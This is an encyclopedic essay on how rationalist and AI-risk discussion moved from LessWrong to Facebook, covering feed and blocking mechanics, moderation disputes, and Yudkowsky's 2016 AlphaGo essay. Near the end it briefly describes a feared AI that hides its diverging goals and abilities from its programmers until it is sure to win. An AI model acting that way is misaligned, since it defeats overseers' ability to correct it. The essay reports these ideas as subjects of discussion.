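# Facebook as a venue for rationalist and AI risk discussion in the mid-2010s

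## How rationalist discussion came to Facebook, and how Facebook displayed it

From about 2013 to 2017, the rationalist community held a good part of its discussion on Facebook, including its arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe. The community is a loose set of people and groups that formed around LessWrong, a community blog about how to reason better, and related blogs. Anyone could look up an argument on LessWrong years after its author wrote it, but whether someone could find one on Facebook depended on who they were, what audience the author had picked and how the company's software ranked posts at the time. In exchange, Facebook gave writers readers who were already on the site and a good deal of control over who could answer. Outsiders today can read many of the posts from those years only in copies or quotations, and can't read some at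 all.

### LessWrong and its dispersal

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It aims to make sure that the creation of machines more intelligent than people turns out well. In November 2006 he began writing about rationality on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he used those posts, later known as the Sequences, to seed LessWrong, a new site where other people could publish too.

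*History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, says that Yudkowsky spent the early 2000s arguing on a mailing list with people whose reasoning exasperated him, then turned to research on AI safety. By this account, he made less progress than he wanted and decided that he first had to teach the habits of thought such research required. AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, was therefore part of the reason Less Wrong existed. Broadly, the worry is that a system far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody would then be able to correct it. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson had already debated on Overcoming Bias how suddenly such a system might arrive. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* notes that MIRI later turned the posts from that debate into an e-book.

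LessWrong was at its busiest from 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at the peak. Around 2013, many of its core members stopped posting. Deku-shrub and colleagues attribute this partly to the growth of the community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people could now meet in person, and partly to other projects that took up their time. Prominent writers also preferred their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject was on topic for LessWrong. Scott Alexander, one of the best known, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Yudkowsky moved much of his writing to his Facebook page, which he could run as he liked. *A Brief History of LessWrong* places the site's steady decline in 2015 and 2016, before a new team relaunched it on new software in 2017.

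Midway through the migration, in June 2015, the opening post of a LessWrong thread titled *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex* listed places where readers had gone. These included Slate Star Codex, Overcoming Bias and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. A commenter added Tumblr, Twitter and a group blog called Carcinisation, and said that many people now talked in their own living rooms and with their Facebook friends, which relieved the urge to post for strangers. Someone who had been reading since before LessWrong existed replied that they wanted to read all of it, but had no time for the socialising needed even to find it, and felt "left behind". These commenters were still reading LessWrong, so their comments do not show how many others had moved to each place.

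### The parts of Facebook that mattered

Most of the record of how Facebook worked in these years consists of the company's announcements and press reports about them. These describe what the software was meant to do, which was not always what a given reader saw.

Each Facebook user has a profile, a page that gathers that person's posts. Friendships are mutual and begin when one user accepts another's request. Poynter (2011) reported that until September 2011, friendship was the only way to connect with someone's personal profile. That month Facebook added a Subscribe button, later renamed Follow. Rait (2011) wrote in *Introducing the Subscribe Button* that users who opted in could let strangers receive their public posts and decide who could comment on them. A personal profile could then work much like a blog with a mailing list.

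Facebook users could make each post public, or limit it to their friends or a chosen list of friends. For most people who joined before May 2014, the first post was public unless they changed the setting. After that, the default for new users was friends-only because, according to Facebook's *Making It Easier to Share With Who You Want* (2014), accidentally sharing with everyone is much worse than accidentally sharing only with friends. Users could also change the audience of old posts, so a post that strangers read and linked to in 2014 might be hidden from them by 2016, with no notice that its audience had changed.

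Groups gave several people a shared place to post. In the version Facebook launched in October 2010, a group's founder could make it open, closed or secret. The Independent explained that anyone could see an open group's members and content, while only members could read the posts in a closed one. Outsiders could not see secret groups at all.

Most people, though, saw a post in their news feed rather than on a profile or in a group. The feed is the stream of posts that Facebook selects and ranks for each user. In August 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of the ranking, described it to reporters. According to The Next Web's *Facebook details ‘Story Bumping’ and other News Feed algorithms* (2013), an average user had about 1,500 stories a day. The software gave each one a score that reflected the reader's relationship to the author and the number of comments and likes,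 and put the highest-scoring stories at the top. It also tracked the reader's last 50 interactions and favoured the people involved in them. An older formula, which Facebook said it had retired, ranked photos and videos above links, and links above plain text, which must have put essays at a disadvantage.

Backstrom announced one change, called "story bumping", that helped slower readers. Until then, new posts had gone to the top at each visit, and posts the reader had not scrolled down to were hard to find later. With story bumping, a relevant post that the reader had missed could return to the top later in the day. In Facebook's tests, this raised the share of stories that people read from 57 to 70 percent. The company also reported that whenever it turned ranking off and showed posts in order of time, people read fewer of them and wrote fewer comments. These results measure how much people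 read and responded, not whether they could find a particular argument again.

In early 2013, comments on an ordinary profile appeared in a single column beneath each post, and users had to tag someone by name to reply to them. ABC News' *Lost in a Sea of Facebook Comments?* (2013) called piecing such a conversation together "a confusing chore". In March 2013 Facebook introduced replies nested beneath the comment they answered, but only for Pages (the public profiles of businesses, brands and the like) and personal profiles with at least 10,000 followers. The new system also reordered conversations for each viewer. According to The Next Web's *Facebook improves its commenting system, bringing threaded comments and replies* (2013), likes, replies and comments from the viewer's friends moved a conversation up, while spam reports moved it down. Two people might therefore see the same dispute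 in a different order. Facebook still ranks comments, but Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* explains that users can switch ranking off on their own profiles unless they have a large number of followers.

### One post on two sites

Suppose that in September 2013 an engineer with 600 friends and 3,000 followers publishes a 2,000-word public post on her profile about why an AI system might resist being switched off. This example uses the rules Facebook described that year.

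In the first hours, the post competes for a place in up to 3,600 feeds. A friend who liked something of hers the day before will probably find it near the top. A follower abroad who reads her regularly but never clicks on anything may not get it at all, because the software has little evidence of that follower's interest. Early likes and comments raise the post's score, so more people see it if close friends respond quickly. A comment can also carry the post into the feeds of the commenter's own friends, so a complete outsider might see it because an old schoolmate argued with the engineer.

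She can let any Facebook user comment or only her friends, in which case her 3,000 followers can read the exchange but not join it. Nested replies require 10,000 followers, so by the hundredth comment on her post, several separate arguments are running through one column and readers have to sort them by name. If she had made the post friends-only, her followers would not have seen it or any sign that it existed. If she had posted it in a closed group, only the members would have been able to read it.

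Within days, newer posts push the engineer's post out of people's feeds. In September 2014, a student who has just finished the Sequences wants to know what people in the community think about switching off an AI system. The post is still public, but very little on Facebook will lead him to it. If he follows the engineer now, he will get only her new posts. Somebody who remembers the old one could send him a link, provided she has not narrowed its audience since. Otherwise he can scroll back through a year of her profile, but only if he already knows to look for her.

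Facebook's search would not have helped him much either. The company announced only in October 2015 that results would include recent public posts by strangers as well as posts by friends. Stocky (2015), in *Search FYI*, put the index at over two trillion posts and suggested searching for "Halloween Costumes" or the Mets in the World Series. Results were personalised and favoured recent posts. The tool was meant for seeing how people were reacting to the news, so it was poorly suited to finding a year-old argument about AI. Outside search engines and web archives covered such posts only in part.

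Now suppose the engineer instead writes her essay a year earlier, in September 2012, and posts it on LessWrong, which ran on code from Reddit, the link-sharing and discussion site. The rules given here come from a version of LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* from about 2014. The software had apparently changed little since 2012, as *LessWrong 2.0*, a post about the site's decline, quotes a complaint that nobody had changed its functions "in ages". The engineer needs a few points of karma, the total of other users' votes on her contributions, to post in the Discussion section, and at least 20 to post in Main, the section for longer, more careful pieces. Anybody can read her post at a fixed address without an account. She can add tags, although a commenter in the 2015 thread remarked that readers did not easily notice them. Registered users vote the post and each comment up or down. Replies appear beneath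 the comments they answer, and any registered user can write one, including people she would not have chosen to talk to.

The student who arrived a year later could find the post in several ways without knowing her name. The site listed all posts by date, newest first, and by score, the wiki had a table of articles for each year, and he could also use the site's search. If he then left a comment, people would see it, because the site listed new comments on one page for Main and another for Discussion, however old the thread. The FAQ said it was worth commenting on "long-dead threads". Even a deleted article stayed at its address, with a note that the author had deleted it.

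Because newcomers could find earlier discussions in the archive, it was also reasonable to expect them to read those discussions. LessWrong Wiki tells them to do their homework before posting on a subject the site has already discussed, and warns that other users may vote down a comment that ignores the archives. An author on Facebook who was tired of answering the same objection could hardly expect this of the student, who had no practical way of knowing that the author had answered it the year before.

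Many writers found posting on LessWrong hard to bear. A post with a bad score stayed visible on the Discussion page, which one participant in *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex* called "a sort of public humiliation". The same person described sitting down enthusiastically to write for the site, thinking of one likely criticism after another, and giving up on the draft within the hour. On Facebook, which had no downvote, people who disliked a post could argue with it or ignore it.

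Another participant doubted that this was an improvement. Without downvotes, the commenter argued, a careful post that takes days of research is rewarded little more than before, while quick debate and pictures of cats get much more reward for the effort, and Facebook groups already showed the results. The commenter offered no figures, and conceded that personal profiles were harder to judge because friendship and sharing also affect what people see there. They also affect whose posts get read at all. A stranger with a few karma points could put an argument in front of all the regulars on LessWrong, but on Facebook the same person's post went to whatever friends he or she already had.

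## Yudkowsky's Facebook page as a forum he controlled

Yudkowsky had less need to worry about finding readers, because he had founded LessWrong and people who had read him there could follow him to Facebook. On Facebook he could keep out people he did not want to argue with, which he had no acceptable way to do on LessWrong. Most of the evidence about his page is second-hand: what LessWrong users wrote about it, and later statements by the people who rebuilt LessWrong and wanted him to write there again.

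### Why he moved

Yudkowsky had moved to Facebook by May 2014, when a commenter in a LessWrong open thread described him as having "taken to disseminating his current work via open Facebook discussions". The commenter understood why this suited Yudkowsky but found it sad for the nostalgic few who remained on LessWrong and for the "identity-paranoid". The latter presumably disliked that Facebook wanted real names, while LessWrong allowed pseudonyms. Someone in the same exchange also complained that older discussions were much harder to find on Facebook, if they could be found at all.

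The fullest account of Yudkowsky's reasons for preferring Facebook comes from a 2015 LessWrong discussion. One participant asked whether he had said that LessWrong drew people into endless point-scoring with "dedicated forum arguers", while on Facebook he could just block anyone he found too tiresome to engage with. The participant was paraphrasing from a partial memory, so the wording may not be Yudkowsky's. Another participant also had the impression that he preferred Facebook because it gave him control. They thought this was fine on his own page but doubted that LessWrong would accept it, because the regulars there disliked tyrants, "even wise and benevolent" ones.

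Another participant said that Yudkowsky occasionally banned people from his own feed and from LessWrong's Facebook group for very low-quality posts, and that he would have been heavily criticised for doing the same on LessWrong. One participant traced his later behaviour to 2010, when he deleted a LessWrong post by a user called Roko and people told him that he shouldn't have. The same person added that LessWrong's ties to MIRI made things worse, since any controversial moderation decision reflected badly on the institute. Somebody else suggested appointing about ten moderators, who would each be able to put a user on public notice and would ban the user once enough of them had done so, but noted that an offender might then pester all ten. A Facebook profile avoided these difficulties, because blocking someone there meant refusing a conversation on his own page, and Yudkowsky did not have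 to decide who could belong to a community.

Yudkowsky had defended moderation since LessWrong's first months. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay of his listed in *Moderation (topic)*, Ravid's index of LessWrong posts on the subject, argues that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. It warns in particular about the fool who writes just well enough that everybody feels obliged to answer, and so comes to dominate the conversation. This is close to the complaint about forum arguers.

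It is less clear whether Yudkowsky had run his own early posts this way. The prolific LessWrong commenter Said Achmiz, who was involved in most of the disputes described below, told people in 2018 to read the comments on posts from 2007 to 2009. He said that harsh criticism had been left up there and that Yudkowsky had answered much of it. If Achmiz was right, Yudkowsky changed how he dealt with critics as well as where he wrote.

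Yudkowsky also explained himself in a comment that came up in *Facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine*, a LessWrong thread about the community's dependence on Facebook. Achmiz thought the comment confirmed his view that Yudkowsky had ended up on Facebook thoughtlessly. Another participant thought it showed only that Yudkowsky wanted "a very different thing" than Achmiz did.

### What he posted there

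The descriptions that survive on LessWrong cover how he ran the page in much more detail than what he posted there. The 2014 commenter called the posts his current work. In March 2016 he posted an essay on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. When MIRI's blog later carried an article in his usual style, a LessWrong reader complained that it repeated things he had posted before. Another replied that he had at least explained the idea from the beginning, which was good for people who didn't want to "scrape through old Facebook rants". Some of his Facebook arguments therefore seem to have reached the open web later in a different form, without the comments or any indication of which post they came from.

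People who followed the page disagreed about how good it was. In a comment on *Meta-tations on Moderation* (Raemon, 2018), a post by one of LessWrong 2.0's developers, Achmiz wrote that he had read many kinds of Facebook threads by rationalists over the years and had found the rigour and the quality of ideas low in all of them. A few had lowered his respect for prominent people, whom he did not name. He also believed that Yudkowsky's writing had got worse over ten years because nobody around him was challenging it. A participant who admired Yudkowsky agreed that a typical post from the Sequences was more impressive than a typical Facebook post, but attributed this to Yudkowsky having already used his best ideas, and said that no author keeps matching their greatest work.

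Neither of them compared particular posts. The Sequences were essays in a planned series and the Facebook posts were informal, so a drop in quality between the two would be unsurprising even if Yudkowsky had never blocked anyone.

### What a block hides

Facebook's block button let Yudkowsky control his page, but blocking someone also affected people who had no part in the quarrel. *Don’t Use Facebook Blocking*, a LessWrong post from about 2020, explains the problem using an example with three people.

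Suppose Person A starts a thread that attracts a lot of comments. Person B, who has blocked many people, posts a comment that gets a long string of replies. Person C, whom B has blocked, wants to join in. Facebook hides B's comment from C, along with all the replies beneath it, including those by A and others who have never blocked C.

Suppose a thread has 40 comments, and 26 of them are B's comment and the replies to it. Because of a block between B and C, C sees only the other 14. C may then raise a point that A dealt with an hour ago under B's comment, and A, who can see all 40 and doesn't know about the block, may conclude that C hasn't bothered to read the thread. B also misses part of the thread, because a block hides each person from the other. One commenter reasoned that someone who blocks many people should therefore see about as little of such a discussion as someone many people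 have blocked.

On his own page, Yudkowsky both wrote the posts and did the blocking. Anyone he blocked could no longer see the post or anything under it, so a block worked as a ban from his forum and left the discussion intact for everyone else. But if he commented on somebody else's post and his comment drew most of the replies, as a well-known person's comment easily might, everyone he had blocked would lose most of a discussion that he was not hosting.

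The post concluded that people who want to take part in serious community discussions on Facebook should block sparingly or not at all. Several commenters defended blocking. One thought mental health was usually a good enough reason and wished the post had acknowledged why people block, but accepted that heavy blockers cannot easily join a big community discussion without distorting it. Another blocked only people whose contributions they considered worthless, and reasoned that nobody lost much if those people couldn't follow along. A commenter also pointed out that B might not want C to know anything about B, even that B was taking part.

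The argument about worthless contributors is weak. As one reply observed, one person's misjudgement can shut somebody out of a discussion in which everyone else would have welcomed them. People also often want those they have blocked to read a discussion, for instance when the community is working out a rule that it expects everybody to follow. Readers whom nobody has blocked can't know that, so they can't be sure they are seeing the whole conversation either. These objections don't undermine the mental health defence, which never depended on C having nothing to contribute, but blocking still disadvantages C and A for the sake of B's peace of mind.

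People Yudkowsky had blocked could still read the comments on his fully public posts by logging out, though they could not reply. This helped less with heated community discussions elsewhere, which were usually at least partly private, sometimes to exclude the people they concerned. One commenter suggested that the host of an important thread could make it public, ask anyone who had blocked likely participants to reply to existing comments and not start new ones, and advise everyone else to check the thread while logged out. Few hosts are likely to have done all this.

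### Hosting and sharing

Achmiz thought that Yudkowsky could have kept his Facebook audience by publishing each piece on his own blog and then sharing it on Facebook. In *Facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine*, he accepted that there was a case for posting things on Facebook but saw none for hosting them there. He wrote that effort and technical skill could not be the obstacle, because many people, himself included, would have set up the blog for free.

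A defender of Yudkowsky's choice replied that people scrolling Facebook read and comment on what is in front of them, and that most never click through. The defender generally ignored links to blog posts too. Achmiz answered that Yudkowsky could paste the full text into Facebook. This seems right for the essays themselves. Friends and followers would have read them on Facebook as before, and the copy outside Facebook would have had a permanent address that search engines could index. This would have taken a few extra minutes per post.

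The comments were harder to deal with. The defender had often seen all the substantive discussion of a rationalist blog post take place on Facebook. The defender also argued that a blog whose owner wanted to block people easily, as Yudkowsky did, had to make commenters sign up. Achmiz proposed making Facebook accounts the only way to log in to the blog. Yudkowsky could then have blocked anyone he liked, but he would have had to police two places, and commenters would still have known that most readers were on Facebook.

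Achmiz also suggested keeping only the essays on the blog and leaving the comments on Facebook. That was easy, but the blog would then lack the discussion that also drew people to the page. Alternatively, he said, Yudkowsky could have had the Facebook comments copied to the blog automatically. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the community, had already built a similar system, but setting one up required a programmer. When somebody proposed a similar link between Facebook and LessWrong, a member of LessWrong's team was unsure whether it was legal to copy people's comments without their direct consent.

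The defender's remaining argument was that Facebook feels casual. The text box and the type are small, and the page is so cluttered that a post doesn't look like the most important thing on it. The defender said readers take this as a sign that the author hasn't tried very hard and shouldn't be judged as if they had. The defender also claimed to have written things on Facebook that they wouldn't have written otherwise. Achmiz suspected that this explanation was invented after the fact, and said that a blog could copy the look anyway.

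The only evidence that Facebook felt casual is self-report, but the defender was not the only person to describe it that way. In April 2017 another blogger contrasted typing in a small box and pressing Enter with filling in a large one and pressing "publish", which the blogger called a scary word. The blogger added that commenting on Facebook felt easy because people knew nobody would repeat their words forever. A blog that keeps a permanent public record can't offer that assurance, even if it copies Facebook's typeface. If the blogger was right, people talked more freely partly because Facebook was so bad at preserving what they said. This probably mattered more to the people who commented on Yudkowsky's posts than to Yudkowsky, who had been publishing on the open web for years.

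Achmiz insisted that Yudkowsky had faced no trade-off, because a blog with its posts copied to Facebook does everything that Facebook alone does. In Achmiz's view, the only effort required was considering the alternatives, so Yudkowsky must either have not cared about the advantages of the open web or have not thought about the matter. Achmiz assumed the latter because it reflected less badly on Yudkowsky. The defender found this assumption implausible, since Yudkowsky already had several other places to publish, including LessWrong and a Tumblr page, and kept choosing Facebook.

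Achmiz had the stronger argument about the essays but not about the discussions, because each of his schemes split the discussions between two sites, left them on Facebook or required someone to write and maintain software. He also left out the obvious possibility that Yudkowsky cared somewhat about having an archive, but not enough to change a routine that worked for him.

### The same controls on LessWrong

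When a new team relaunched LessWrong, some users still preferred Facebook. One of them, who expected nitpicking on LessWrong, wrote in a thread there on moderation that Facebook's tools for archiving and finding posts were "abysmal", but that a technical fix existed. The user thought Facebook had otherwise largely solved the problem of letting different groups talk under different rules.

A member of the LessWrong team replied that the community might preserve its culture on Facebook but could never have formed it there. Facebook's users bring strong habits from the rest of the internet, and the site gives authors few ways to change them. Authors can't display rules of conduct beside the comment box or have poor comments collapsed by default, and readers can't vote them down so that they get less attention. Another reply added that people's mothers, college friends and rationalist friends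 all meet under the same post with different ideas of good manners. Most authors complained about this half-heartedly and neither set rules nor removed anyone.

Yudkowsky removed people from his page, so it was better placed than most to develop its own culture. But many of his readers had learned how to argue from Overcoming Bias and LessWrong before they read him on Facebook, so the page doesn't show that a culture could have started there. The claim fits the community's history, although it came from someone who was building the alternative.

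In early 2018 the LessWrong team gave the site's authors some of the control that Yudkowsky had on Facebook. The announcement, *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, describes two conflicting considerations. The front page was a public forum and ought to reflect the whole community, but the best authors had to feel safe posting and would feel punished if they lost control of a post whenever the team promoted it to the front page. After consulting leading contributors, including Yudkowsky, the team compromised. Users with more than 100 karma could moderate comments on their personal blog posts, and users with more than 2,000 could moderate comments on all their posts, including those on the front page.

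Authors first had to choose one of three moderation styles, which told commenters what to expect. "Easy Going" authors deleted only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors tried to uphold particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors deleted anything they judged annoying or counterproductive. Authors could then delete a single comment, with or without a public notice, or delete a comment and all its replies without leaving a trace. They could also ban a user from one of their posts or from all of them. The software privately sent commenters copies of their deleted comments.

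A ban under these rules was narrower than a Facebook block, because the banned person could still read the post and all the comments, and could answer in a post of their own. In the earlier example, C would have seen all 40 comments. Deleting a whole thread went further than a block, because it removed other people's replies along with the offending comment for every reader.

Achmiz objected most to invisible moderation, which he called "a recipe for disaster," and said that the site needed, at the very least, a public log of every deletion and ban. He pointed to Slate Star Codex, where Scott Alexander also moderated under a declared reign of terror but kept a public register of bans and marked each one in red in the thread where it happened. Another commenter worried that few readers would search a central log to find out how many critics an article's author had banned, so a discussion could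 look balanced when it wasn't. Achmiz suggested marking the affected posts with a flag that led to the log.

Another commenter thought it futile to argue about the merits. Yudkowsky had made it clear, the commenter wrote, that he would take part only if he could block commenters and delete comments without trace. The features allowed exactly that, with thresholds that happened to include him and exclude most other authors. The commenter thought the team had probably made the right call, but wanted it to stop presenting the decision as one of principle.

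Oliver Habryka, the site's head administrator, largely conceded the point. He replied that Yudkowsky was happy to copy his writing to LessWrong only if he could delete things there, and that this "was definitely a big consideration". But Habryka said he had wanted authors to moderate their personal blogs before the team spoke to Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky had not asked for control over front-page posts. Yudkowsky had asked for deletion without trace. Habryka had independently considered this as a way to deal with spam, since one repeat offender had left more than 100 comments on a single post, but he doubted that the team would have built the feature in that form without Yudkowsky. He liked the idea of a public log, and the team later built one.

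Raemon defended the new rules at length that February. Raemon accepted that critics might hold back if authors could silence them, but argued that authors also held back, or stayed on Facebook, when they had no control over the replies. Much of the community's thinking already took place in private, and newcomers had to know the right people to hear of it. A LessWrong post whose author had banned a few critics could therefore be more open than the same post where it would otherwise likely have appeared. This argument is strong only if the tools bring authors back. One commenter proposed making Yudkowsky a moderator without giving everyone else the new powers. Raemon didn't think this was obviously wrong, but didn't expect authors to abuse the tools much, and said the team could reverse the change if they did. A LessWrong user later remarked that the changes had failed to bring Yudkowsky back,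 and that he now seemed to spend more time on Twitter than on Facebook.

The dispute resumed in 2025, after an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Under the 2018 announcement, a commenter argued that author bans rely too much on people's rationality, because authors have to judge their critics when their own judgment is most likely to be biased. A moderator replied that a banned critic could write a separate post, which was more likely to correct the record than a comment deep in a thread. The answer was that readers of the original post would have more trouble finding such criticism, and that a ban must suppress something or authors would gain nothing from it. Another moderator admitted sharing the worry about suppression, but thought that some people were unpleasant enough to justify a ban. Achmiz preferred an ignore button, which would hide a person's comments only from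 the author.

In August 2025, Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years (Habryka, 2025, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*). His main complaint was that Achmiz wore authors down with questions that took far longer to answer than to ask, and implied that anyone who didn't answer was ignorant. The moderators had encouraged authors to use their own moderation tools against this. According to Habryka, Achmiz responded that authors who did so could only be acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment, and he went back to the same behavior after a three-month limit on his commenting. Earlier that summer, Habryka had told Achmiz that his comments were discouraging authors, including Yudkowsky, from using the site.

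*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a May 30, 2026 reply by a long-standing LessWrong author, disputes much of this. Its author asked Scott Alexander, who was also on Habryka's list, and Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience of him. Another author on the list had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had turned positive. The reply includes no such check of Yudkowsky's view.

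The reply mainly argues that the controls from 2018 were already enough. Authors now needed 50 karma to ban people from their personal posts and still needed 2,000 for the front page. Eight users had banned Achmiz, and he had not tried to get around those bans with other accounts. The reply argues that the moderators objected instead to his continued criticism of the ban tool elsewhere on the site. It defends his right to criticise the tool and agrees with him that author bans let people suppress criticism, but it still supports keeping them so that people who can't stand each other can share a website.

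## Yudkowsky's March 2016 essay on AlphaGo

In March 2016, while the computer program AlphaGo was beating one of the world's best Go players, Yudkowsky posted an essay on Facebook using the match to illustrate several ideas about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published a copy on its website on 15 March, so anyone can compare the text with how Go programs have played since. The copy omits the Facebook comments, including an argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson.

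### The match with Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Black moves first, so White receives points in compensation, 7.5 in this match. The half point ruled out a draw. A win counts the same whatever the margin, even if it is only half a point.

Chess programs of the 1990s searched through enormous numbers of move sequences. Go offers too many moves at each turn for that to work well, and programmers had no good rules of thumb for judging a position. Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, gave AlphaGo two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. One suggested promising moves and the other estimated who was winning. AlphaGo used both in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explored sequences of moves and concentrated on those that looked best so far.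 DeepMind trained the program on records of human games and then had it improve by playing against itself.

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook on 27 January that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before very powerful AI. He said that Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov had not been such a sign, but that AlphaGo's win was. He took it as a hint that human intelligence might rest on fairly simple methods, which researchers were beginning to find, and this alarmed him. A participant in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo* quoted the post when somebody asked how much the result mattered. A critic replied that the argument proved too much, since people could have said the same about searching through moves when programs beat professionals at chess. Another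 participant remarked drily that Yudkowsky had spoken, so the discussion was over.

AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, held the highest professional rank, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the top three players in the world. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Lee at first predicted that he would win in a landslide. On the eve of the match, however, users of the prediction site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning. AlphaGo and Lee played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March for a $1 million prize. AlphaGo won the first three, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

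### Why the games looked even

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) began with the first two games. In each, professionals had thought that Lee was doing well and that the game later turned in AlphaGo's favour. A viewer in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reported that Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, still expected Lee to win the first game when Lee resigned. Yudkowsky suspected that there had been no turning point and that Lee's chances had perhaps been shrinking slowly all along. The professionals might have missed this because AlphaGo was maximising its probability of winning, whatever the margin.

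Suppose a program has to choose between a move with a 90 percent chance of winning by half a point and a move with an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. If every loss is by half a point, the first move yields an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, and the second 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 15.9. A program built to maximize points would play the second move. A program built to win counts every win as 1 and every loss as 0, so it would play the first, which scores 0.9 rather than 0.8. Over a hundred such games, it would win about ten more than the other program, though all its wins would be by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

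A professional who judges the position by counting territory sees the program pass up almost twenty points. Over several such choices, the program's chance of winning can climb from 60 to 90 percent while the territory count stays nearly even, and the professional may not find out until the end who was ahead.

A participant in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* objected that nearly all game programs play to win, so playing to win could not by itself explain why AlphaGo's games were hard to read. The rest of the explanation is probably that spectators rely on territory as a rough running score in Go. Checkmate in chess has no margin, but territory can be counted during play, and the player with more of it usually wins.

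The evidence that Lee had been losing throughout was weak. In one of the first two games, AlphaGo's internal statistics showed high confidence about half an hour before Lee resigned, which is little evidence about the opening hours. Another professional, Myungwan Kim, recognised before Redmond did that AlphaGo was winning. Lee said after the second game that he had never thought he was ahead, though one participant attributed this to the courtesy Go players customarily show a winner.

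### The ideas in the essay

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo's lack of a visible lead to explain edge instantiation. When a process searches very hard for the highest score on some measure, it often finds an extreme solution that lacks the features people associate with good ones. Human players who are winning tend to have a visible lead, but AlphaGo played without one. A related idea, the unforeseen maximum, is that the best solution may not look the way people predicted. People had expected a strong program to gain territory early, but the only goal DeepMind gave AlphaGo was to win, and the best way to win looked different.

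Both ideas matter for AI risk because designers might give a very capable system a goal that seems safe only because they imagine the system reaching it in an ordinary way. AlphaGo is a mild example because only the spectators' expectations were wrong. The program won, as DeepMind wanted, and did nothing its makers would have wanted to prevent.

Yudkowsky called the next property instrumental efficiency. A player is efficient to an observer who cannot reliably pick out its mistakes. Such a player need not be perfect. He compared it to the stock market, where prices sometimes move a long way but an ordinary person can't predict the direction. If a professional thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, he argued, people should conclude that the professional has misjudged one of the moves. He applied the same rule to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make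 as many paperclips as possible. He advised readers to predict its behaviour by imagining a time machine that always outputs whichever action leads to the most paperclips, rather than by giving the AI a human psychology. They could then ask whether any action a person can think of would do better.

Cognitive uncontainability means that people can't hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their heads. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave the example of a chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In the AlphaGo essay, he added a stronger version, in which people see the strategy and still don't understand why it works. He imagined someone in the eleventh century with unlimited time to look through designs for cooling a house. This person would throw away the plan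 for an air conditioner, because nobody then knew how pressure relates to heat.

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post about the match, describes a small example from the second game. AlphaGo played a move towards the middle of the board, where Redmond thought another reply was more normal. The blogger at first thought it looked like a beginner's move. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to answer. None of them could see what the stone would be worth later.

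Yudkowsky's larger fear was of an AI that notices its goals differ from its programmers' and hides both the difference and its own abilities until it is nearly certain to win. He thought AlphaGo was probably doing nothing of the kind. It had learned by playing copies of itself and probably had no model of Lee or of people at all. The games looked close because of the structure of Go and how professionals play when they are losing. Still, he wrote, the match was a reminder that someone facing a smarter opponent may not know anything is wrong until it's over.

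Yudkowsky also discussed the pace of progress. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee came five months after the one that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first visitor to overpopulation in those five months. He also thought a program would spend little time near the level of the best humans, since there was no reason for its progress to stop there. While the first game still seemed in doubt, he had tweeted that a 3–2 result for either side would surprise him most.

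### The fourth game

Yudkowsky posted the essay on the night of 11 March in California (12 March in Seoul), while AlphaGo was winning the third game. Lee won the fourth game the next day. AlphaGo responded badly to his 78th move, a stone wedged between its own in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move and that its estimate of its chances did not reflect this until about move 87. It then played several moves that looked foolish to the commentators and were in fact foolish.

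The loss most weakened the essay's claim about instrumental efficiency. Anyone who followed the essay's advice during the fourth game would have assumed that AlphaGo's bad moves had a purpose too deep for people to see. In a note above the text, Yudkowsky conceded that the game had at least partly invalidated the essay and that readers should take it with a grain of salt. He had been surprised, and did not know whether AlphaGo's flaw was fundamental or a surface bug. He also suggested that the "Kasparov Window" might be wider than he had thought. This was his term for the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its weaknesses and sometimes beat it.

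In an addendum, he conceded that the even-looking games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of play beyond human understanding. The earlier example shows how one rule might produce both the close wins and the strange loss. Suppose the program is behind and estimates that a solid move gives it a 3 percent chance of winning, while a crude trap gives it 4 percent. It plays the trap, although a competent opponent will see through it and gain several points. A program that ignores the margin does not try to keep a loss small, and if its estimates are slightly off, it may lose a position that a patient player could have saved.

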